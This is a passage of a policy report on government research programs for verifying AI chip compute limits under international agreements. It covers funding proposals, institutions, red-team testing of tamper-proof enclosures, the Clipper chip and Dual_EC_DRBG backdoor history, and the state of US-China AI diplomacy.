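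A chip program could also stage violations, as Vela did with its muffled explosion. One team would hide a training run on real accelerators while another tried to find it. DARPA's TRUST program used a red team in a similar way, but that team altered chips before delivery instead of playing an owner who cheats. A chip program could also follow the example of TRW's contract and pay the designer of an enclosure more for every month that hired attackers fail to open it undetected.

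Vela's scale would be harder to match. Its seismic research before 1970 and its satellites together cost $357 million, or very roughly $3.5 billion at today's prices. That is 35 times the top of Petrie and Aarne's cost range for developing FlexHEG. A chip program would not have to pay for rockets, but how long Vela lasted matters as much as its budget, because the treaties that used its seismic research came decades after the first grants.

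A chip program would have to be more open than Vela was. Soviet scientists could see Vela's results, but *seismograph diplomacy* finds that the United States presented its seismograph network to host countries as basic science and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. Hosts could tolerate this, since a seismograph only records the ground and gave their scientists useful data. Chinese officials already suspect hidden functions in American chips, and a single undisclosed one would probably end their cooperation.

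### What a chip program could not copy

The United States could launch a satellite or install a seismograph in a friendly country without Soviet permission. Soviet engineers couldn't tamper with either one, and Washington could use the readings whether or not the Soviet government trusted them. An explosion also sends out waves that no government can stop, whereas an AI training run emits very little that another country could measure. Satellites may detect a large data center and its heat, but not whether its accelerators are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Timing a chip's replies from another country comes closest to Vela's approach, but it still relies on a key inside the chip.

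The unmanned stations that Berkner's Panel on Seismic Improvement proposed are a better comparison for a chip mechanism. They would have stood on Soviet soil, with maintenance visits every 30 to 60 days, and the panel warned that someone might occasionally feed them false signals. The United States could rely on distant seismographs when it gave up on stations near the test sites. Inspectors of AI chips have no similar fallback, because even a monitor on the network cables needs access to the building.

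Seismologists also had the advantage that earthquakes don't change to avoid detection, so a record from 1963 was still useful decades later. A new generation of accelerators may need a new enclosure, a new meter and another round of attacks to test both.

The 1988 measurements show that rivals can accept each other's instruments at very secret sites. But they came 14 years after the treaty they were meant to support, and involved only one explosion in each country. An AI agreement might need instruments running year-round in every large data center.

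## Proposals for a government research program on AI chip verification

Research on AI chips could start before negotiations do, unlike Vela, which began while diplomats were negotiating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) argues that early research would make an agreement more likely by lowering its cost and easing the parties' security concerns. Several American proposals would have the government pay for such research.

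Two proposals come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) would have NIST lead an effort to build governance features into exported AI chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) would fund the research through existing federal bodies. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who both worked on FlexHEG, called for a dedicated program. Baker and colleagues propose an order of work and name several possible funders. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a verification project in a national laboratory and a defense contract with Nvidia if the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI.

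| Proposal | Leader | Product | Money and time | Testers | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | NIST, with other agencies | A security module in every export-controlled AI chip | No sum; 18 months to 4 years | Outside hackers, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Export control |
| CNAS, December 2024 | Existing research bodies | Location checks first, then limits on use | No sum or overall schedule | The same | Export control |
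| IFP essay, 2025 | A DARPA-style program or a new nonprofit | A FlexHEG prototype | About $30 million; 3 years | Independent researchers | Safe spread of AI at home and abroad |
| Baker and colleagues | No single leader | Chip features, network taps and sensors | No sum or schedule | Companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest | International agreement |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A Department of Energy laboratory | Chip mechanisms and remote sensing | No sum; about 18 months for a prototype | Not specified | International agreement |

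### What the programs would build

The module in CNAS's January report would check a chip's firmware and, where the rules require one, its operating license. If either were out of date, the chip wouldn't run. The December paper proposes starting with location checks and supporting research on two stronger mechanisms. With "offline licensing", a chip uses up its license as it works and then slows down or stops. "Bandwidth bottlenecking" allows fast communication only within a fixed number of chips. If the limit were 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run at the 10^26 cap would take almost eight years. The limit would become less useful if developers learned to train a model over slow connections between many such groups.

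The IFP essay calls for a single device that can check many rules. Its design goals cover four of the five requirements: a key that nobody can clone, signed proof of how much computation a model took, protection against tampering, and a design open to outside experts. They omit the fifth, affordable cost. The essay leaves energy use, performance and maintenance mostly to a later stage, when industry would turn the prototype into a product. This is risky because an accelerator's heat and the need for repairs affect the enclosure's design from the start.

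Baker and colleagues would spread the effort across six layers for verifying an agreement, each meant to work largely independently of the others. Only one uses features inside the chip. Two use devices outside it, either network taps or sensors that measure quantities such as power use, and some versions of these could be added to existing accelerators. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

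Each technical layer has its own research problems. For example, an inspecting party that relied on power readings would need to predict how much power a declared job should use on a given cluster, and to recognize code that the owner had written to fool a partial re-run of the job. These are largely software problems, so a program that paid only for chip design would not address them. The three layers that depend on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff.

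### Thirty million dollars and the private grants

Only the IFP essay names a sum. It estimates that $30 million would pay for a prototype at technology readiness level 5–6, meaning one that works in a realistic environment.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) breaks down the $4.1 million in private grants for FlexHEG research. The investor Jaan Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. The company TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and four American universities about $1 million between them. At $300,000 per person-year, the whole round would pay for about 14 person-years of work, while Petrie and Aarne's estimates for FlexHEG add up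 to 42–82 person-years.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy planned to give another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds. It preferred designs that could reach existing chips within one to five years, through a firmware update or an added device. It also considered a seed grant of $2–10 million for a new organization that would produce a working FlexHEG in two to three years. Even $10 million would pay for only 33 person-years, so the organization would soon need more money. Longview also invited researchers to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA program.

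The 2024 round and Longview's planned grants total $6.1–14.1 million. The IFP program would therefore cost two to five times as much as two years of private funding, or more if donors gave less than planned. Its cost would still be small for a government, about the price of 1,000 accelerators.

A budget of $30 million may be too small. If labor costs $13–25 million, as Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply, $5–17 million would remain for making prototypes and paying people to attack them. DARPA's SHIELD program had $50 million for a simple radio tag, and Britain spent £37.5 million on the Morello prototype alone. Still, $30 million might produce one enclosure and processor for one model of accelerator, which would be enough to show whether the idea works.

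The proposed schedules all leave out the time needed to put the hardware into data centers, at least two to four years by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

The same few donors also support some of the policy research. Tallinn and Longview are among the donors to the RAND center that produced Baker and colleagues' report. DALHAP Investments has supported both that center and CNAS's December paper. RAND and CNAS say that donors don't influence their findings, but a public program would bring in reviewers from outside this group.

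### Choosing an institution

DARPA could pay several teams to try competing designs at once, which is the main strength of a DARPA-style program according to the IFP essay. Such a program usually has one manager and a fixed term, which suits making a prototype quickly. But a verification device would need new firmware after each security flaw and perhaps a new enclosure for each generation of accelerators, so someone would have to take over when the program ends. SHIELD's manager said its tag had reached readiness level 6, the top of the range in the IFP essay, yet no organization is known to have adopted it. Vela lasted much longer because governments kept needing its results.

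NIST can bring companies together and write standards, but it rarely builds products. CNAS's January report therefore proposes that chip companies do most of the research. NIST would publish standards and sample designs and lead a group with staff from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies. Outside laboratories could develop enclosures. However, NIST can't make companies follow its standards, and its firmware guidelines took almost six years to lead to Caliptra.

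The December paper proposed dividing the work among bodies that already had staff and money. Natcast would announce a program on hardware-enabled mechanisms, the packaging program would develop tamper-proof casings, and the Microelectronics Commons would make early prototypes. Within a year, Natcast had closed and the packaging program was in doubt. Using an existing body saves the time needed to set up a new one, but an unrelated dispute can then end the verification research.

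A focused research organization is a nonprofit that a funder creates to solve one technical problem within a set time. According to the IFP essay, it would work faster than competing DARPA teams because all the engineers would be in one organization. It could also publish every design as the work progressed, so Chinese engineers could point out weaknesses before anyone made a chip. But it would finish with a prototype and no buyer.

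The essay predicts demand for verification from AI companies and their customers. It compares verification to the odometer, which let honest sellers of used cars prove how far a car had been driven. Some customers may pay for proof that a cloud company is running the model they ordered. But the comparison doesn't apply to a cap on training, which mainly benefits people other than the accelerator's buyer. Many sellers also wound odometers back, which suggests that people may tamper with chip verification too.

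A government could solve the problem by committing in advance to buy verification processors if they survive a year of attacks. An order of 12,500, one for each server in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, would cost $12.5 million at $1,000 each. A research organization could show this commitment to a chip factory, which would otherwise have little reason to take the project seriously.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a national laboratory and suggests Sandia, which worked on the Vela satellites and still researches remote sensing and verification. Sandia has permanent staff, so it could maintain a device for decades. She would bring in Nvidia's engineers through a defense contract, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritize the contract.

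Nvidia knows its accelerators better than any outsider and can change their silicon. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a mechanism that Nvidia had designed for an American weapons laboratory. A design made for Nvidia's chips might also not work on accelerators from Google or Huawei. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to work with foreign researchers and points out that verification research needs less secrecy than building advanced AI. A defense contract would make that cooperation harder.

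### Paying companies with market access

Both CNAS reports propose encouraging chip companies to do their own research by offering them easier access to foreign markets. The January report calls this an "advance export market commitment". The name comes from contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a vaccine. In CNAS's version, the government would promise market access instead of buying anything. For example, the Department of Commerce would promise not to extend export controls to new countries if a company added certain security features to its chips.

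The December paper uses the United Arab Emirates as an example. Exporters needed a license to sell AI chips there, but Commerce would normally grant it. CNAS would keep this rule for chips that can verify their location and have Commerce normally refuse licenses for those that can't. A company that expected to sell 10,000 accelerators there at $30,000 each would have $300 million in sales at stake, ten times the budget in the IFP essay.

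However, companies would add only the features on Commerce's list. That list would reflect American export policy, so it would not include a seal that lets a Chinese inspector check an American data center.

Commerce also can't make promises for Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the annual defense bill is due to include three measures on the sale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Congress might close the market while a company spends four years redesigning a chip in return for easier licenses.

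### Who would attack the prototypes

CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale. This could begin immediately because it requires neither a new chip nor an international agreement. Unlike DARPA's online bug bounty, it would require the organizers to provide the hardware. Lending five H100s to each of 20 teams would require $3 million worth of chips.

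Longview Philanthropy has more detailed plans for testing. It wants researchers to examine the memory that holds an accelerator's secret keys and the code that checks its firmware at start-up. It's particularly interested in flaws that no software update can fix, since these would remain until the next generation of chips. It would also pay for contests in which one side builds a protection and the other tries to defeat it.

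Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies or government safety institutes first pilot the methods voluntarily. Intelligence agencies, or entrants in an international contest run by NIST, would then carry out the hardest tests by attacking the methods. Manufacturers would become involved last, for large-scale production. This order keeps the best attackers from wasting time on unfinished designs and lets engineers correct a flaw before it is in millions of chips.

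An intelligence agency is the most realistic stand-in for a cheating state, but flaws found in a contest with entrants from several countries are less likely to stay secret. The prizes would have to be large, since a researcher who could sell a flaw to a government for $5 million has little reason to reveal it for $100,000.

The IFP essay relies on openness to attract outside experts and doesn't say how much of the $30 million would pay for testing. Anyone can look for mistakes in a published circuit design, but very few people can test an enclosure without a laboratory and a supply of accelerators to destroy.

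### Export control or an agreement between rivals

The two CNAS reports are mainly about export control, though both say the same mechanisms will probably help verify later agreements. The IFP essay lists seven uses, including private safety tests, limits on training and protection against the theft of AI models. It does not list agreements between states, although a device that measures training computation could be used for one. Only Baker et al. and Hastings-Woodhouse design their programs around states that want to check each other.

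Who has to trust the chips depends on whether the program is meant to support export control or an international agreement. For export control, only American officials need to trust a chip that an American company designed. An agreement would require Chinese officials to trust it too, which affects who may take part in the research and how much of it is public. Starting with export control would produce earlier results and experience with attackers. But China would first encounter the technology as a way to enforce restrictions against it, and might then reject even a well-designed version for an agreement.

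### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The full text, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention chips or hardware and proposes no budget or institution.

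Fortune (2026) described the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. According to the blog thezvi, which supports the letter, the ambiguity is deliberate and useful because it allowed people with different views to sign. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, separately called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Verification hardware could be part of that, but so could inspections or reporting rules. The letter shows that many people in the industry want the government to prepare for an agreement, but it doesn't request research on chips.

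### Objections and replies

Critics worry that governments would use the mechanisms for surveillance. CNAS's December paper cites the Clipper chip as an example to avoid and proposes limiting what each mechanism reveals. A location check can show a chip's maximum distance from a server without giving its address, and a chip can sign a statement about its total computation without exposing the owner's code. This is a good solution as long as the owner can check that the chip sends nothing else.

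The reply is weaker on the related fear of a remote shutdown. CNAS says it doesn't support a power to switch chips off at will, and that several governments and companies might have to approve each license. But the issuers could still stop a chip by refusing to renew its license, as with FlexHEG. Baker and colleagues also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, and they would exclude small-scale computing from verification.

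Another objection is that new security features create new targets. A thief who stole the key for signing licenses could license every smuggled chip, and an attacker who blocked renewals could stop lawful chips from working. CNAS replies that research on these mechanisms would also help AI companies protect their models from theft. It proposes introducing the mechanisms in stages, with the most hostile settings last. It also concedes that a rushed mechanism could force a difficult choice between security and usability, which is an argument for funding research before setting deadlines as short as the 180 days in the Senate's Chip Security Act.

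Exporters would have to pay to redesign their chips, and some foreign customers might refuse to buy them. CNAS argues that the existing controls already hurt exporters, because they cover many harmless buyers and encourage foreign companies to avoid American parts. With better information about where chips are and what they do, the government could restrict fewer sales. But exporters would benefit only if the government then relaxed its controls, and Congress shows little sign of wanting that.

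The industry also doubts that tracking would work, which is hard to reconcile with the private assurances that Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia gave him. But those assurances concerned only location tracking, probably the cheapest of the proposed mechanisms. An enclosure or a new meter inside the chip would cost much more, so the industry's doubts about those mechanisms deserve more weight.

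### Adoption so far

None of the five proposals appears to have become a government program, although classified research would not be public. The US government had shown some interest before the first CNAS report. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public to propose hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested it might exempt chips with such hardware from some export controls. CNAS then recommended an executive order to create the NIST-led group, but no such order seems to have followed.

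ARIA has come closest to funding verification hardware for its own sake, but it paid only for studies. The Chip Security Act is aimed at stopping chip smuggling and provides no research funding.

Recent diplomacy has focused on other subjects. In November 2026, VOA reported, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Of the four places that CNAS named in January 2024 as especially important for coordinating policy on chip mechanisms, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

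The shared test methods that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss would examine how a finished model behaves. They can't show how much computation was used to train it, or whether the other side is secretly training another.

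## Why the programs were not aimed at treaty compliance

None of the main government programs on chip security was meant to show whether a state was keeping an agreement on AI. The simplest explanation for the older ones is that TRUST began around 2007, CHERI in 2010 and SHIELD in 2014, when hardly anyone was proposing limits on AI training. But the CHIPS research programs, ARIA's Scaling Trust and a 2026 program called AI Forge are more recent, and they were not meant for this either. Possible reasons include the agencies' missions, the customers they served, the attackers they had in mind and the lack of a treaty.

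### Missions that allow verification but don't require it

DARPA's mission is to develop new technology for American national security. NIST supports American industry through measurement and standards, and its CHIPS research office is meant to strengthen American chipmaking. Under its founding law, ARIA must consider the benefit to Britain's economy, science and quality of life. These missions don't mention verifying international agreements, but they don't rule it out. DARPA worked on Project Vela for 37 years under the same general mission, and ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG reports.

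DARPA ran Vela because the Secretary of Defense assigned it to the agency. Nobody has given DARPA a similar order for AI chips. Instead, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which resulted in *AI Forge*.

### What AI Forge covers

DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Forge in June 2026. The program brings universities, leading AI companies and government agencies into one forum that will fund university-led research. According to NSF, the program has 15 research challenges. Interpretability means making an AI system's decisions understandable to people, control means keeping the system acting as its operators intend, and adversarial robustness means keeping it working under deliberate attack.

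DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out ten challenges on interpretability and control. They concern the behavior of AI systems, and none is about measuring how much computation a chip has done. The closest to verification is a challenge on provenance, which involves recording an AI system's history from training to deployment. Researchers might do this with cryptographic signatures and reproducible training runs. Officials should be able to answer the question "What exactly is running?" before they use a system.

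An inspector in a foreign data center would ask the same thing. But a military buyer can demand honest records from its supplier, while a state trying to hide a training run could sign a false record or keep none.

DARPA justifies the program by saying that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The same is true of verification hardware, so a lack of commercial demand can't explain why the government hasn't funded it.

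AI Forge could probably pay for some of the work. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, lists about $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to one year. That might cover the tamper-evident enclosure in the FlexHEG plans. The organizers intend to revise the list of challenges every six months, so they could add one on verification. But they invited only American universities to respond, and the AI Action Plan's instruction doesn't mention agreements with other countries.

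### Customers who wanted their own equipment protected

The intended users of each program mostly wanted to protect equipment they owned or would buy:

| Program | Whom it was meant to help | Main suspects |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | Military buyers of spare parts | Counterfeiters and dishonest distributors |
| TRUST and TIC | Agencies ordering chips from outside factories | The factory |
| AISS | Chip companies with few security specialists | Cloners, key thieves and makers of hardware Trojans |
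| CHERI | People and companies running ordinary software | Hackers exploiting memory errors |
| NIST's firmware guidance | Organizations that own computers | Malicious software |
| AI Forge | Military and intelligence users of AI | Unreliable AI systems and people who attack them |

For verification, the owner would have to move to the last column. No customer in the table had a reason to ask for that.

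Some commercial hardware restricts its owner. CNAS mentions video games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The game company wants this because cheaters drive away its other customers, but a verification chip has no paying customers with a similar interest in the restriction.

The programs' aims are better explained by who their customers were than by the agencies' missions. This holds even for Vela, since the State Department and the White House wanted its results for the test-ban talks. No department has asked for research on AI chips in the same way.

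### A threat model with nobody to trust

Security engineers usually make a problem manageable by assuming that some party is trustworthy. TIC depended on a trustworthy American factory, and NIST's firmware guidance depends on a trustworthy manufacturer. But in an agreement between rival states, every company involved may be working for the side being inspected.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification features inside AI chips. They also caution that many of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks. Few researchers have taken up these problems, because a method that works without trusting any supplier is harder to develop than an ordinary security product and is of little use to companies that trust their suppliers.

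Ordinary chipmakers also have commercial reasons to accept weaker security. Aarne and Petrie observe that chipmakers cut back on security testing to release new products sooner. Buyers often can't tell a secure chip from an insecure one, so extra testing adds few sales. A company's security features may also depend on the rest of its proprietary design, which makes them hard for other manufacturers to copy.

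A difficult threat model explains why existing products would need so much more work, but it doesn't fully explain the absence of a program, because DARPA exists partly to fund research that companies find too difficult or risky.

### Talks that don't yet need chip verification

A treaty would give engineers a list of requirements, but American and Chinese officials are not negotiating a treaty. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's official account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes both agreements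 in nearly the same terms. Neither account mentions limits on training or inspections of data centers.

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that later talks might cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place.

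The incident channel mainly needs people and rules, which the governments could put in place without changing any chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

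When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A meter on an accelerator couldn't verify human involvement, because it would count the same number of operations whether an officer approved an attack or an AI system launched it alone.

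Testing before release is the topic most likely to create a need for verification hardware. If both states promised to test whether each advanced model could help with biological weapons, and to deploy only the models that passed, each would want proof that the other's data centers were running the models it had tested. A signed report from the accelerators could provide that proof, if the inspecting party trusted the accelerators. But Bessent described only an exchange of testing methods, which requires no such promise.

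A binding agreement also looks politically a long way off. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role, so the two governments disagree even about where rules should come from. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

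Although the lack of a treaty explains the lack of research well, it is a poor reason to put the research off. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the technical work is the same whatever rules states choose. Under almost any rule, inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a data center used, and whether it also did work that it didn't declare. Engineers can start on these problems now and adjust details such as the size of any cap later.

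Waiting could also leave too little time to deploy on-chip metering. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. The partial test ban followed the crisis by ten months, whereas metering would take years to reach enough data centers.

### The Clipper chip

Even if DARPA were ordered to develop a verification chip, other states would have to trust a device from an American defense agency, and the Clipper chip shows why they might refuse.

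The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993 for use in encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government planned to split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. To make this possible, the chip sent a block of data with each call containing that call's key, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. The receiving chip would not work unless the block had a valid checksum, a short number for detecting altered data.

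The National Security Agency kept the encryption method secret and had the chip made resistant to reverse engineering so that its owners couldn't discover the method. This tamper resistance made independent inspection harder, and buyers couldn't check whether the agency had built in any other way to listen.

The mechanism didn't work reliably for the government either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the checksum was only 16 bits long. An owner could submit random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries (2^16) on average. The two telephones would then encrypt the call normally, but the police would receive a useless block. A verification chip with a similar flaw would let a cheating owner send false reports, and honest owners would still worry about hidden functions.

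### Two suspected weaknesses in American standards

Publishing a design helps but may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards.

One was the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s. Its designers did not explain how they had chosen the tables of numbers it used, and critics suspected a deliberately hidden weakness. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The standard's key was too short, but the suspicion about the tables seems to have been wrong. That suspicion lasted for years because nobody had justified the design in public.

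The suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST published in 2006, was better founded. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It takes its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the bits the generator leaves out, and then calculate

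*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the generator's next secret number, and so all its later output. If a verification chip used such a generator to create its signing key, anyone who knew *d* might be able to predict the key and forge the chip's reports. A foreign inspector could read the whole circuit and confirm that it contained the published points, but still not learn whether anyone knew *d*. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

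The parties to an agreement would therefore need to choose such numbers together or use a public procedure that rules out a hidden relationship.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosure that protects the other bloc's accelerators. The builder would then want it to be as strong as possible. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because the builder could hide a way in it to shut down the other side's chips.

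### Limits on joint inspection

Export rules could prevent engineers from different countries from reviewing a chip together. According to CNAS, American rules on "deemed exports" restrict the transfer of technology and source code to foreign nationals even inside the United States. If an American laboratory showed a visiting Chinese engineer the controlled design files of an advanced chip, it might be exporting technology without a license. CNAS reported that American policymakers were considering expanding these rules in 2024.

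These rules generally don't apply to technology its owner has already published, which is another reason to use an open design for the verification chip, though the accelerator's own design would stay secret. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, and seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that it follows its specification. They note that governments or private donors could easily add to such projects' limited resources.

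Government secrecy is harder to avoid. If American engineers found a new way to open an enclosure, explaining it to Chinese colleagues might help China open American military equipment that uses similar protection. The engineers could report that the enclosure had failed without saying how, but the Chinese side would have to take their word for it. Chinese experts would face the same problem. A joint team could avoid some of this by testing only attacks that are already public, but it would miss the attacks a state is most likely to use.

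### Would general security research be enough?

CNAS expects research on export controls and on protecting AI models from theft to also help verify agreements. If so, governments can continue their current programs and adapt the results once they have a treaty.

The argument is sound for individual components. Signature checks, defenses against side-channel attacks and better imaging of chips are useful whoever the attacker is. Export control is also closer to verification than most of the other programs are, since a smuggler possesses the chip and has a reason to deceive the authorities. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. General security research would improve that standard.

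The argument is much weaker for a complete system. An AI company that protects its models from thieves controls the alarms, so it could switch them off to cheat on an agreement. CNAS itself says that commercial mechanisms don't usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access and would need considerable strengthening. Aarne and Petrie are more pessimistic. They expect that designs made for other purposes would often lack the right features as well as sufficient security.

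Export controls also apply only to chips with some connection to the United States. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, the most advanced it could buy with a license, as it tried to develop its own. If that continues, mechanisms in exported American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Verification would then depend on Chinese manufacturers adding a mechanism to their own accelerators, which American export rules cannot require.
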